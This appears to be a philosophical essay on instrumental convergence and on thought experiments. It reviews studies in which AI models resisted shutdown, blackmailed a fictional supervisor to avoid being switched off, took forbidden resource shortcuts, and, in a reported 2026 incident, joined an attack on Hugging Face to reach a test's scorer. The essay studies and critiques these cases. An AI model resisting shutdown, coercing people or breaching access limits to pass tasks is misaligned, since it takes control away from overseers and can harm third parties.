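Tarsney's doubt about ranking options by power when we don't know an agent's goals also concerns the counting of outcomes. Suppose that a fortune would make five outcomes possible and a good reputation three others. Because Turner and colleagues can swap any outcome with any other, their method favours the fortune. By contrast, absolute power would include nearly everything that the other options make possible, so we can rank it first without counting. Tarsney's doubt is therefore less comforting than it first appears, because people worry most about agents with a good chance of absolute power.

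In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a similar counting argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument held that training will probably produce a schemer, because far more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than would not. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn.

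Suppose someone trains a network on ten thousand labelled pictures of cats and dogs and shows it ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the ten pictures, and only 56 of them get at least eight right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would do this well about 5 per cent of the time. Trained networks do this well much more often, so the labellings can't be equally likely.

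Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, answered that this refutes only a bad way of counting. He said we should count the ways of producing a behaviour, such as the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, rather than the behaviours themselves. Far more settings produce a simple pattern than any particular messy one, which helps explain why networks learn. A better count might still favour scheming if goals that lead to it are simple enough for training to find easily. This is a fair defence of counting in general, but it means we learn very little from a list of possible goals until we know which of them training favours.

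Turner and colleagues say that their vote counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage an agent to seek power in harmful ways.

In the two-door example, the robot's likely choice depends heavily on how reliably training gives it the goal its designers intended, which lets people switch it off. If we are 90 per cent sure that training has done so, and treat the robot's goal as random only in the other 10 per cent of cases, the probability that it takes the right-hand door is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 per cent. If we are only 50 per cent sure, the probability is 37.5 per cent. The 0.75 comes from the model, but we have to study AI systems to learn how reliable training is.

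## Checking the argument against the behaviour of AI systems

Instead of relying only on imagined machines such as Omohundro's chess robot, researchers can now give a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, control of a computer and watch what it does. In tests, some models have avoided being shut down, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on another company's servers. Instrumental convergence could explain this behaviour, but so could several less interesting theories.

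### Turning the argument into a prediction

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on may help with one and hinder another. Companies train AI assistants to finish their work, follow instructions and avoid harm. We can't say whether an assistant will resist a shutdown until we know how it weighs these goals. Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk needs a stronger claim, about agents whose actions would lead to a catastrophe. That claim is harder to support, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the things an agent might want.

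If nobody says beforehand what the system's goals are, instrumental convergence can fit any result. A defender can say that a model that resists was protecting its task, and that a model that complies gave more weight to obedience. A useful prediction has to meet three conditions:

1. It names a kind of system and gives some reason, apart from the behaviour under test, to think that the system has certain goals.
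2. It says in advance what the system will do, in what circumstances and roughly how often.
3. It picks out a result that rival explanations would not equally lead us to expect. By Bayes' rule, a result that is just as probable on a rival theory gives no reason to prefer either.

Suppose a model is sorting invoices on a computer that will switch off at five o'clock, and it could cancel the shutdown against its owner's orders. "The model will sometimes cancel the shutdown" is a poor prediction, because it would come true if the model pressed buttons at random. A better prediction is that the model will cancel the shutdown much more often when it still has invoices to sort than when it has finished. The same difference should appear when the job is translating letters or checking a bridge design, and clearer orders shouldn't remove it, so the prediction could turn out wrong on any of these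 points.

At least four rival explanations need ruling out:

- *Ambiguous instructions.* A model may have orders both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown, without knowing which comes first. If this is the cause, resistance should stop when somebody makes the order of priority clear.
- *Imitation.* The text used for training includes stories about machines that refuse to be turned off. It also describes how people deceive each other and gain power. A model that is continuing a familiar plot should misbehave more in a dramatic scene than in a dull one.
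- *Habits rewarded in training.* If training rewarded high scores however the model got them, the model may have learned to try anything that might earn a pass. The behaviour should then be most common in tasks like those it trained on.
- *Faults in the test.* The task may be impossible, the story may leave no acceptable way out, or the scoring may count harmless behaviour as resistance. Repairing the test should change the result.

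Habits are the hardest of these to separate from instrumental convergence, because a system that has learned to do whatever raises its score is much like Omohundro's chess robot, except that its goal is a score rather than chess. But a system acting from habit repeats what worked before, while one that reasons about means should also use means it has never tried, and should do so for goals that training never rewarded.

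### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the experiment, a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that using the command again would run a script that turned the model off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

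Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising. The models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they explained that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the current task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when they said the instruction took priority over all others.

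Google DeepMind's interpretability team then re-examined the test with three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the team told them they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also stopped resisting when the team gave the reason for the shutdown, which was that they would be erased and replaced by a more capable system.

That last result is especially useful because the two explanations predict different things. If the models had been protecting themselves or some lasting goal of their own, being told they would be permanently removed should have made them resist at least as much. A reason for the request should have helped if they were unsure what the user wanted, and it did. For these three models and this task, ambiguous instructions seem to be the better explanation. This doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which doesn't apply to agents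 that have no strong goal of the relevant kind.

Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain away, because "Allow yourself to be shut down" is a fairly plain request and the model did not comply about seven times in ten. Thorstad replies that the problem lies mostly with one model out of thirteen, that this is one study of one task, and that nothing in the task could cause significant harm. These are good reasons not to infer that most models resist shutdown, or that future ones will do so when the stakes are high. But one such model is enough to show that developers can release a system that often does not comply with a request to stop.

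### Blackmail at five o'clock

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a version of Anthropic's summary, in which the company reported that models from every major developer tested were sometimes willing to do similarly harmful things, and that it knew of no such case outside experiments.

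Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect the blackmail, because an agent with almost any goal would have reason to prevent its own shutdown. But the scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and a threatened machine, and a model trained on thrillers might produce blackmail because it fits the plot. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The test therefore shows that Claude 4 could choose blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

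A variation could help to separate the explanations. Suppose the emails also made it clear that the supervisor had no power to cancel the shutdown, so blackmail would achieve nothing. A model that was choosing means to an end should then give up on blackmail, while one that was acting out a plot might still go ahead.

A more direct test of imitation would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text would leave out stories about dangerous machines. If both copies resisted shutdown equally often, those stories could hardly be the main cause. Even then, the models might have learned blackmail from accounts of human blackmailers, and those accounts would be much harder to remove. Summerfield and colleagues point out that descriptions of human schemes are bound to be in the training data, and that models may copy and generalise these schemes as they do other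 kinds of planning.

### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers wrote down impressive cases like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs that mostly repeated a demand for an orange.

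Summerfield and colleagues think that many studies of AI have made similar mistakes. Some rely on anecdotes. People often repeat the story that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines, but they seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In another study, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating, but object that the study's definition of cheating also covered moves that were merely unexpected and may just have been bad.

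Many studies also lack a suitable comparison. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also given information that another is better, and it wavers between the two. Summerfield and colleagues think this has the same form as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, though nobody would consider the dessert case a threat to humanity. The dessert case would make a good control, because if a model wavers equally often in both cases, its behaviour in the shutdown case probably has nothing to do with survival.

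They also warn against describing models as if they had human beliefs and desires. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown that they want to rob banks. Likewise, a model that plays a ruthless assistant in one story may behave quite differently in another.

Summerfield and colleagues consider several replies. One is that anecdotes are enough if we only want to know what a model can do in the worst case. They answer that even then we need to know whether the behaviour would happen again. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be a cheat or may have made one mistake. Another reply is that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving fast. They agree, and accept that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control.

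A third reply is that the danger is so serious that we should accept weaker evidence and act before it is too late. The counterargument is that judging evidence by the importance of the outcome leads to groupthink. This seems right about what to believe, but a small chance of disaster can still justify precautions, as with the lifeboats.

### A forbidden shortcut at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) deals with many of these complaints. It tested ten models on seven fairly dull office jobs done on a computer. In one, a team has run short of credits, and the model has to keep the company's cloud services from slowing down as a result. It can scale the services back, ask for an extension, or take credits from another team, though taking them requires the finance department's approval. Other jobs offer a chance to tamper with shutdown controls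 or to use an account with greater privileges.

Each job came in eight versions that differed in controlled ways, and each model did every version three times, giving 1,680 runs, or 210 per version. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows seven of the versions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the standard and blocked versions, and the other counts can be calculated from the differences they report.

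| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, permitted route open | 4 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Success described as critical, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions in which the models had permission to take the shortcut. They took it 17 times when it helped them finish the job and once when it didn't, which suggests that they took it because it helped. Random behaviour wouldn't produce this pattern. Imitation of dramatic stories doesn't explain it well either, and adding more dramatic language made almost no difference. Vague rules raised the number of times models took the shortcut from 4 to 14, so ambiguity accounts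 for some of the behaviour. But models broke a clear rule 37 times when they couldn't finish the job without breaking it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked the records of all 86 cases and found good evidence in 83 that the model had taken a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of these the model had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the relevant limits. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took them from another team and said that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished.

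This is evidence for the *instrumental* part of instrumental convergence, since the models chose a means because it served an end. It is much weaker evidence for *convergence*, which concerns agents with different final goals. All seven jobs may have given the models the same goal of completing whatever the user had asked for. A habit of completing tasks, repeatedly rewarded in training, would produce the same results. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't confirm the thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

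Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the cases. In a small follow-up on those three jobs, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the permitted route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. If a reminder is enough to change what a model does, its tendency to take the shortcut depends on details of training and instructions, and we can't infer it just from the fact that the model pursues tasks.

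Seven short jobs are a narrow sample, and none of them could have harmed a real person. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 runs that a model had recognised the test, but models might have recognised it in other runs without saying so, which the search could not detect.

### Following one model through training

Someone who accepts the convergence argument might expect a model to become more inclined to seek power as training rewards it for reaching goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests this on a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The last stage of the model's training used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to maths problems, and rewards correct ones.

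They gave 76 tasks to sixteen saved versions of the model. Yufei He and colleagues had published these tasks in 2025 to test for such things as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI system, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed that kind of reasoning:

| Point in training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
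| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The final fall is probably real. Between the first and last of these points, thirteen tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and three changed the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time.

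The rise in the middle is less certain. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75 per cent of answers on average, but on only 55 per cent at step 200, little better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Alparslan and colleagues therefore advise caution about the exact rates. Their statistical model also has the trend change direction at step 200, where the rate was highest. Since they had no reason to choose that step before seeing the results, the model gives little independent support to the pattern.

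The study is evidence against the simple view that more reinforcement learning always makes a model talk more like Omohundro's robot, but it is only weak evidence against the convergence thesis. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems may not give a model any lasting goal in the world, and Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training may instead narrow the model's behaviour to whatever the checking program rewards. They also measured what the model wrote about imagined situations, and a model can write about evading shutdown without tending to do it.

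### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident happened during a test but caused real damage. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, communicated, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

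There were warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report mentions unexpected communication between agents as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

People first took the attack for an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI had said that they were only trying to solve the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's report concluded that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". METR later gave a somewhat different account, in which the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that they could not complete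 in the intended way. They had already worked out what the hidden data must be, but believed that a scoring system would read their records and reject an improperly obtained answer, although OpenAI ran no such check.

METR used an AI system to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
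|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Help for other agents | 21 |

These figures may be unreliable, partly because METR didn't check the sorting in detail. The AI system GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The agents' reasons also come from what they wrote while working, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that such writing may only partly reflect what determines a model's behaviour.

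Even so, we can rule out ambiguous instructions as the main explanation. The instructions required agents to use only the intended flaw, and METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

A fault in the test certainly contributed. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be beaten in the intended way, and METR thinks that impossible tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. The isolation between agents also failed. These faults explain why the agents had a motive and an opportunity, but not why they acted on them. An agent with an impossible task could have said so, as GPT-5.5 did when the credits ran out.

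Instrumental convergence explains more. The agents had many different tasks but went after the same few things, such as access, credentials and information, which would help with nearly all of them. Omohundro also predicted that a goal-seeking machine would try to break into other machines, although he didn't name a particular kind of system or say when this would happen.

But habits rewarded in training explain most of this too. Whatever their tasks, the agents were all trying to get a passing score, so the incident doesn't show what agents with unrelated final goals would do. If training had often rewarded them for passing by any means, we would expect them to look for any means of passing here. The 700 agents were also copying each other's plans, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 700 independent pieces.

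Omohundro's robot is a poor model for some of the agents' behaviour. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results would help the others. Some of them had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had less to lose than it seems. Bostrom also allows that software with many copies may not protect any single copy. But each agent had its own task, so a robot that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help the others. One researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they accepted assignments from each other so readily.

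The agents may also have been imitating accounts of hackers who work in groups. Such accounts are common, but nobody has shown how much they contributed. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a fuller investigation would need, among other things, permission to run the models again in similar situations and to search the training data for earlier incidents. Removing parts of the training data and comparing the results would help even more. If the same agents also broke into other systems when their tasks were possible, or when no score was at stake, a faulty test and a habit of chasing scores would be much less convincing explanations.

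For now, the incident is good evidence that existing AI systems will sometimes break clear rules to gain access that helps them with a task. It is only weak evidence for instrumental convergence over a habit of chasing scores as the explanation. The two explanations could both be correct, since rewarding a system for high scores could give it the kind of goal that the argument assumes.

The table compares these results with the four claims in the argument: possibility, convergence, design and forecast.

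| Result | Claim it supports | Rival it doesn't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Three models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs | Possibility, weakly | Ambiguous instructions |
| Grok 4 still did so in 72 per cent of runs after a request to comply | Design, for one model | Ambiguous instructions; habits rewarded in training |
| Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor | Possibility | Imitation; a story with no acceptable way out |
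| Models used a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't | Design, but only that models choose means to a task | Habits rewarded in training |
| OLMo-3's rate rose from 25 to 46 per cent, then fell to 12 | None | Unreliable scoring, especially for the rise |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Design, in one setting | Habits rewarded in training; imitation; impossible tasks |

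## Thought experiments that the classification cannot sort

Lennox's distinction separates Darwin's wolves from Einstein's lift. It also separates the claim that an AI system could seek power from the forecast that one will. But some thought experiments test both what a theory can explain and whether it is true, and others test neither. This is not much of a criticism of Lennox, who only meant to describe how biologists use imagined cases, though it matters to anyone who wants to use the distinction more widely.

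### When a failed explanation refutes a theory

In 1958 Francis Crick asked how a living cell makes thousands of different proteins. Cells make sugars and fats with specialised enzymes. If each protein also had its own enzyme, then, as Schlaepfer and Weber retell the argument, the enzyme that makes haemoglobin would need a second enzyme to make it, because enzymes are themselves proteins. The second would need a third, and so on without end.

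The series cannot close in a loop, with the last enzyme making the first, because there would be too few enzymes. If a cell has N kinds of protein and a different enzyme makes each one, then all N must be enzymes that make proteins. But haemoglobin carries oxygen and makes nothing, so at most N − 1 of them can be.

This is a scope test, since the question is whether specific enzymes could explain the proteins in a cell. They couldn't, so the theory that each protein has its own enzyme is false.

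The best defence of the distinction is that a scope test leaves a theory's truth open only if the theory passes. This seems right, but it means that failing the test bears on the theory's truth far more than passing does. And a failure refutes the theory only if the test was sound, and Jenkin's test was not.

### Maxwell's demon

A successful scope test can also show that a claim is true, if the claim is only that something is possible. The best-known case is Maxwell's demon, which sorts fast molecules from slow ones at a door between two boxes, but philosophers disagree about its result. Brown and Fehige write that Maxwell showed how it is possible to violate the second law of thermodynamics. Schlaepfer and Weber call the scenario physically impossible and think physicists need to explain what prevents it.

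Both descriptions can be right, because there are two claims here. One is that heat could collect in one box by chance. Suppose that five fast molecules and five slow ones wander independently between two equal boxes joined by an open door. Each molecule spends half its time in each box, so the probability of finding every fast molecule on the right and every slow one on the left is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

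This would happen fairly often even without the demon. For 100 molecules the probability is about 1 in 10³⁰, and a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. So if heat is the motion of molecules, the second law is overwhelmingly probable but not certain. The demon does on purpose what would almost never happen by chance, and imagining how the sorting could happen is enough to show that the law is only probable.

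The other claim is that some device could sort the molecules reliably. According to the standard answer, which Schlaepfer and Weber summarise, the demon would have to find out how fast each molecule is moving and in which direction. This would generate enough *entropy*, roughly a measure of disorder, to offset what the sorting removes. If so, no working demon is possible, although molecules may still sort themselves by luck. But this answer is circular unless there is some reason, other than saving the second law, to believe that gathering information produces that much entropy.

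Lennox's distinction doesn't help with the demon, because here the scope test and the truth test are the same test. A defender of the distinction can rightly say that the demon establishes a possibility and leaves open whether heat ever does flow that way, but it is more useful to ask what kind of possibility it establishes. Schlaepfer and Weber explain that biologists often start with every value a trait could logically have and then narrow these down to the ones that are biologically possible. An animal that lays a million eggs a year for ten thousand years is logically possible but not biologically possible.

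### Theories with nothing yet to explain

Darwin was trying to explain species, which already existed. No AI takeover had happened when Bostrom described his paperclip maker in 2003 or when Omohundro described his chess robot in 2008, and none has happened since. Saying that instrumental convergence "could explain" a takeover therefore only means that we can describe one coherently, and we can also coherently describe a superintelligence that does something harmless, such as gardening.

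In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They think we can judge how plausible such futures are, but cannot prove or disprove them. They also repeat the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about "if and then" reasoning. A writer might begin with "if AI systems came to run the power grid" and, a page later, discuss what to do about it as if this were certain to happen. Nordmann calls this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

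One reply is that a theory about the future can explain related facts that people have already observed. For example, instrumental convergence explains why people with very different aims nearly all want money. This is a real success, but people's shared evolved nature is a rival explanation. Some people enjoy being richer than their neighbours whatever they plan to buy, and an AI system might have no such desire.

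Another reply is that a scope test can prepare us for later facts. In the murder case, finding a train before the doctor reported didn't make the nephew any more likely to be guilty, but it changed how much the time of death would count. Omohundro's argument was in a similar position until researchers could observe AI agents and compare rival explanations of their behaviour. So Bareis and colleagues' view seems too pessimistic about the argument's individual steps, several of which researchers have begun to test. Their view is more accurate about human extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm it.

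### Crick's code and other aids to discovery

Crick rejected specific enzymes and concluded that cells must use a code, in which the order of the chemical letters in DNA determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. The four letters make only 16 pairs, too few for the 20 amino acids, so he proposed triplets. There are 64 triplets, 44 more than needed, so either several stand for the same amino acid or some stand for none. Experiments later showed that both are true.

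Schlaepfer and Weber tentatively suggest that Crick used this reasoning to generate hypotheses, not to evaluate them, because experiments were still needed to establish how cells make proteins. That seems right about his proposal of triplets but not about his rejection of pairs. Rejecting pairs was an ordinary scope test, with a hidden assumption that every word has the same length. Words of one and two letters together would give 4 + 16 = 20, exactly enough for the 20 amino acids. Morse code mixes lengths in this way, but it relies on a pause after each letter, and the code in DNA turned out to have no pauses. Proposing triplets gave experimenters something to look for, but it neither tested what a theory could explain nor gave a reason to believe the theory.

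*Philosophical Thought Experiments as Heuristics for Theory Discovery* argues that philosophers have neglected the use of thought experiments to discover theories. Praëm and Steglich-Petersen admit that almost anything can help someone think of a theory, including a hearty breakfast or a bump on the head. Thought experiments are more interesting if they help regularly and make it unsurprising *which* theory the person thinks of. Gettier's case of the job applicants meets this standard. Smith's belief is true by luck because he inferred it from a false one, so an obvious way to repair the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is to add that knowledge can't rest on a false belief.

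Levy (2024), in *Thought Experiments Repositioned*, gives an example from Bertrand Russell. Whenever the factory hooters sound in Manchester, workers in London leave their posts, but the hooters don't cause them to leave. This counts against the theory that a cause is simply whatever regularly comes before its effect. The example also suggests what the theory is missing, and J. L. Mackie proposed that some process must connect a cause to its effect. Levy accepts that philosophers may sometimes think of the theory before the case, and that it is often hard to tell which came first.

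Russell's and Gettier's cases still fit the classification, because they are truth tests that also suggest something new. Ronald Fisher's organisms with three sexes don't fit it, because he offered a good idea for a thought experiment without giving an outcome that could be used to assess a claim. In 1930 he wrote that anyone who wants to understand why there are always two sexes should work out what would happen if there were three or more, but his book never returns to the question.

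### Thomson's violinist and an imagined poll

Thomson's violinist, who needs the use of your body for nine months, concerns what people may do rather than what happens. Brown and Fehige set out the argument she was attacking:

1. A fetus is an innocent person.
2. All innocent persons have a right to life.
3. Abortion results in the death of a fetus.
4. So abortion is morally wrong.

The music lovers who connected you to the violinist could use the same reasoning to argue that unplugging him is wrong. If their argument fails, so does the original argument, unless the two cases differ in a way that matters.

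The story doesn't test what a theory could explain, and no observation would show whether you may unplug yourself. Someone who thinks moral claims can be true or false will call it a test of truth, because it gives a reason to reject a moral principle. Someone who thinks moral claims only express attitudes may find it just as persuasive but can't call it a test of truth. This is a small problem for the classification, since such a person needs a substitute for "true" everywhere in ethics.

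Imagined cases can also fix what a theory's terms mean. In 2002, Denny Borsboom and colleagues drew attention to thought experiments that have a function *within* a theory, and statistics provides an example. Suppose that 52 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen voters support a proposal, and a pollster reports with 95 per cent confidence that between 49 and 55 per cent of all voters do. On the usual interpretation, understanding "95 per cent confidence" requires us to imagine the pollster repeating the poll endlessly with new samples and calculating a new range each time. About 95 per cent of those ranges would contain the true figure. This doesn't mean that the true figure has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 49 and 55 per cent.

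Nobody will ever run the other polls, and we learn nothing new about the voters by imagining these polls. One could answer that this isn't a thought experiment, because its outcome isn't used to assess a claim. That answer saves the classification by excluding the difficult case, which is fair as long as nobody then says that the two classes cover every use of an imagined case.

### One scenario with opposite uses

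Brown and Fehige credit Alisa Bokulich with the point that thought experiments can be "rethought". A critic of Thomson could add that your careless driving had ruined the violinist's kidneys, and many readers would then feel less free to unplug him.

In a famous case from 1930, Einstein and Niels Bohr didn't even need to change the scenario. Einstein imagined a box full of light, with a clock inside that opens a shutter and lets out a single particle of light at a set time. Weighing the box before and after gives the mass it has lost, and E = mc² then gives the particle's energy. So it seemed possible to know both the energy and the time as precisely as anyone liked. According to quantum theory, the uncertainties in the two must satisfy, roughly,

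ΔE × Δt ≥ h

where h is Planck's constant, a very small number.

Bohr used Einstein's own theory of gravity to answer him:

1. To weigh the box, we hang it from a spring and read its height. If we read the height to within Δq, quantum theory makes the box's momentum uncertain by at least h/Δq.
2. Suppose that the weighing takes a time T. To detect a difference in mass of Δm, its effect on the momentum has to exceed that uncertainty, so gTΔm > h/Δq, where g is the strength of gravity.
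3. In general relativity, clocks run at different rates at different heights. An uncertainty of Δq in the height makes the clock uncertain by Δt = gTΔq/c².
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives Δt > h/(c²Δm). Since c²Δm is the uncertainty in the energy, ΔE × Δt > h.

Einstein used the box as a truth test against quantum theory, and Bohr used it to show that the theory survives. This raises a problem for Norton, who thinks that thought experiments are arguments. If Einstein and Bohr had different arguments, it seems they had different thought experiments and were talking past each other. But if one thought experiment can correspond to several arguments, it is unclear in what sense it is an argument. The first half of this dilemma isn't very convincing, because Bohr disputed Einstein's premise that weighing the box wouldn't affect the clock, so they were not talking past each other.

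James McAllister goes further and holds that a thought experiment is evidence only when and where people accept the premises that make it evidence. Stevin's chain would not persuade someone who expected to build a perpetual motion machine. The best defence of the classification is to classify each *use* of a scenario rather than the scenario itself. This answers the objection, but it means that we can't classify "the clock in the box" without saying how it is being used.

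Even a single use of a thought experiment can be classified differently depending on the reader. Levy discusses a case that Michael Scriven published in 1962. You reach for a cigarette, knock over a bottle of ink and stain the carpet. You can explain the stain by saying what you did, without citing any law of nature. The case is a counterexample for a philosopher who holds that every explanation must include a law, but an illustration for someone who already thinks that naming a cause can be enough.

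### How-possibly explanations

Scriven was attacking Carl Hempel's theory that to explain an event, we have to derive it from laws of nature and earlier conditions. Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, attacked the same theory with a case from baseball. A radio announcer says that a long ball is going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. Listeners know that the fence is twenty feet high, so they can't understand how he caught it. In fact, the fielder had run up the ladder to the scorekeeper's platform.

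Dray calls this explaining *how-possibly*, because it removes the reason for thinking that the catch couldn't have happened. Explaining *why-necessarily* would show that the catch had to happen. The ladder doesn't show that, since the fielder could have climbed it and dropped the ball. Dray denies that this makes the explanation incomplete. He argues that it completely answers the listeners' question, and that anyone who demands more has changed the question. He concedes that once we have heard how something could happen, it always makes sense to ask why it had to, though the reverse isn't true.

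Many philosophers of biology have disagreed with him. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, traces their view to Robert Brandon, who argued in 1990 that how-possibly explanations are ordinary explanations with too little evidence. Brandon thought that an ideally complete explanation of an adaptation needs five kinds of evidence:

- that natural selection has acted on the trait
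- why the environment favoured it
- that animals inherit it
- how the population was structured, including how genes moved between groups
- which form of the trait came first

By this standard, Darwin's wolf example has a little of the evidence it needs. The greyhounds are evidence about inheritance, but Darwin only imagined the shortage of slow prey. David Resnik also considered such explanations incomplete, but valued them because they help researchers decide what to investigate next.

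Patrick Forber sided partly with Dray in 2010. He distinguished *local* how-possibly explanations, which concern particular things such as the wolves of the Catskill Mountains, from *global* ones, which use a formal model with no particular population in mind. A global explanation only has to show that an outcome is consistent with certain information, so it can be complete. The calculation in which a useful gene spreads from one animal to nine hundred is a global explanation, and fieldwork on wolves would not make it more complete. In 2012 Thomas Reydon published a comment on Forber whose title describes how-possibly explanations as "genuine explanations and helpful heuristics", and Forber (2012) replied in *Conjecture and explanation*.

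Pearson thinks Forber's account leaves out too much, because biologists also ask whether a general *strategy* of explanation suits their subject. He compares this to investing, where a bold strategy can be right for somebody who wants high returns and can accept losses, even if the shares they pick do badly. In the nineteenth century, Wilhelm His built simple physical models of how animals develop. Pearson thinks such models can completely answer the question of whether that approach is suitable, even if they leave out much of what happens in an embryo.

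Dray and Brandon seem to be talking about different things. Dray's ladder was really there, but a listener who guessed that there might have been a ladder would have had only a potential explanation, which is closer to what Brandon meant and to what a scope test provides. Verreault-Julien draws a clearer line in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, where how-possibly explanations establish claims about possible explanations and how-actually explanations establish claims about actual ones. This seems better than Brandon's line because we can have overwhelming evidence that something is possible. The wolf story, for example, might fully establish that natural selection could produce a given result while providing very little evidence that it did.

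Brainard (2020) also insists, in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, that we distinguish showing *that* something is possible from explaining *how*. A spectator who saw the catch but not the ladder knows that the catch was possible, but not how. *Elucidating and embedding* (2025) further divides how-possibly explanations into those that describe a possible process and those that show where something fits among a limited range of possibilities. Darwin's wolves seem to belong to the first group and Crick's count of possible codes to the second.

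### Is a mere possibility a reason to act?

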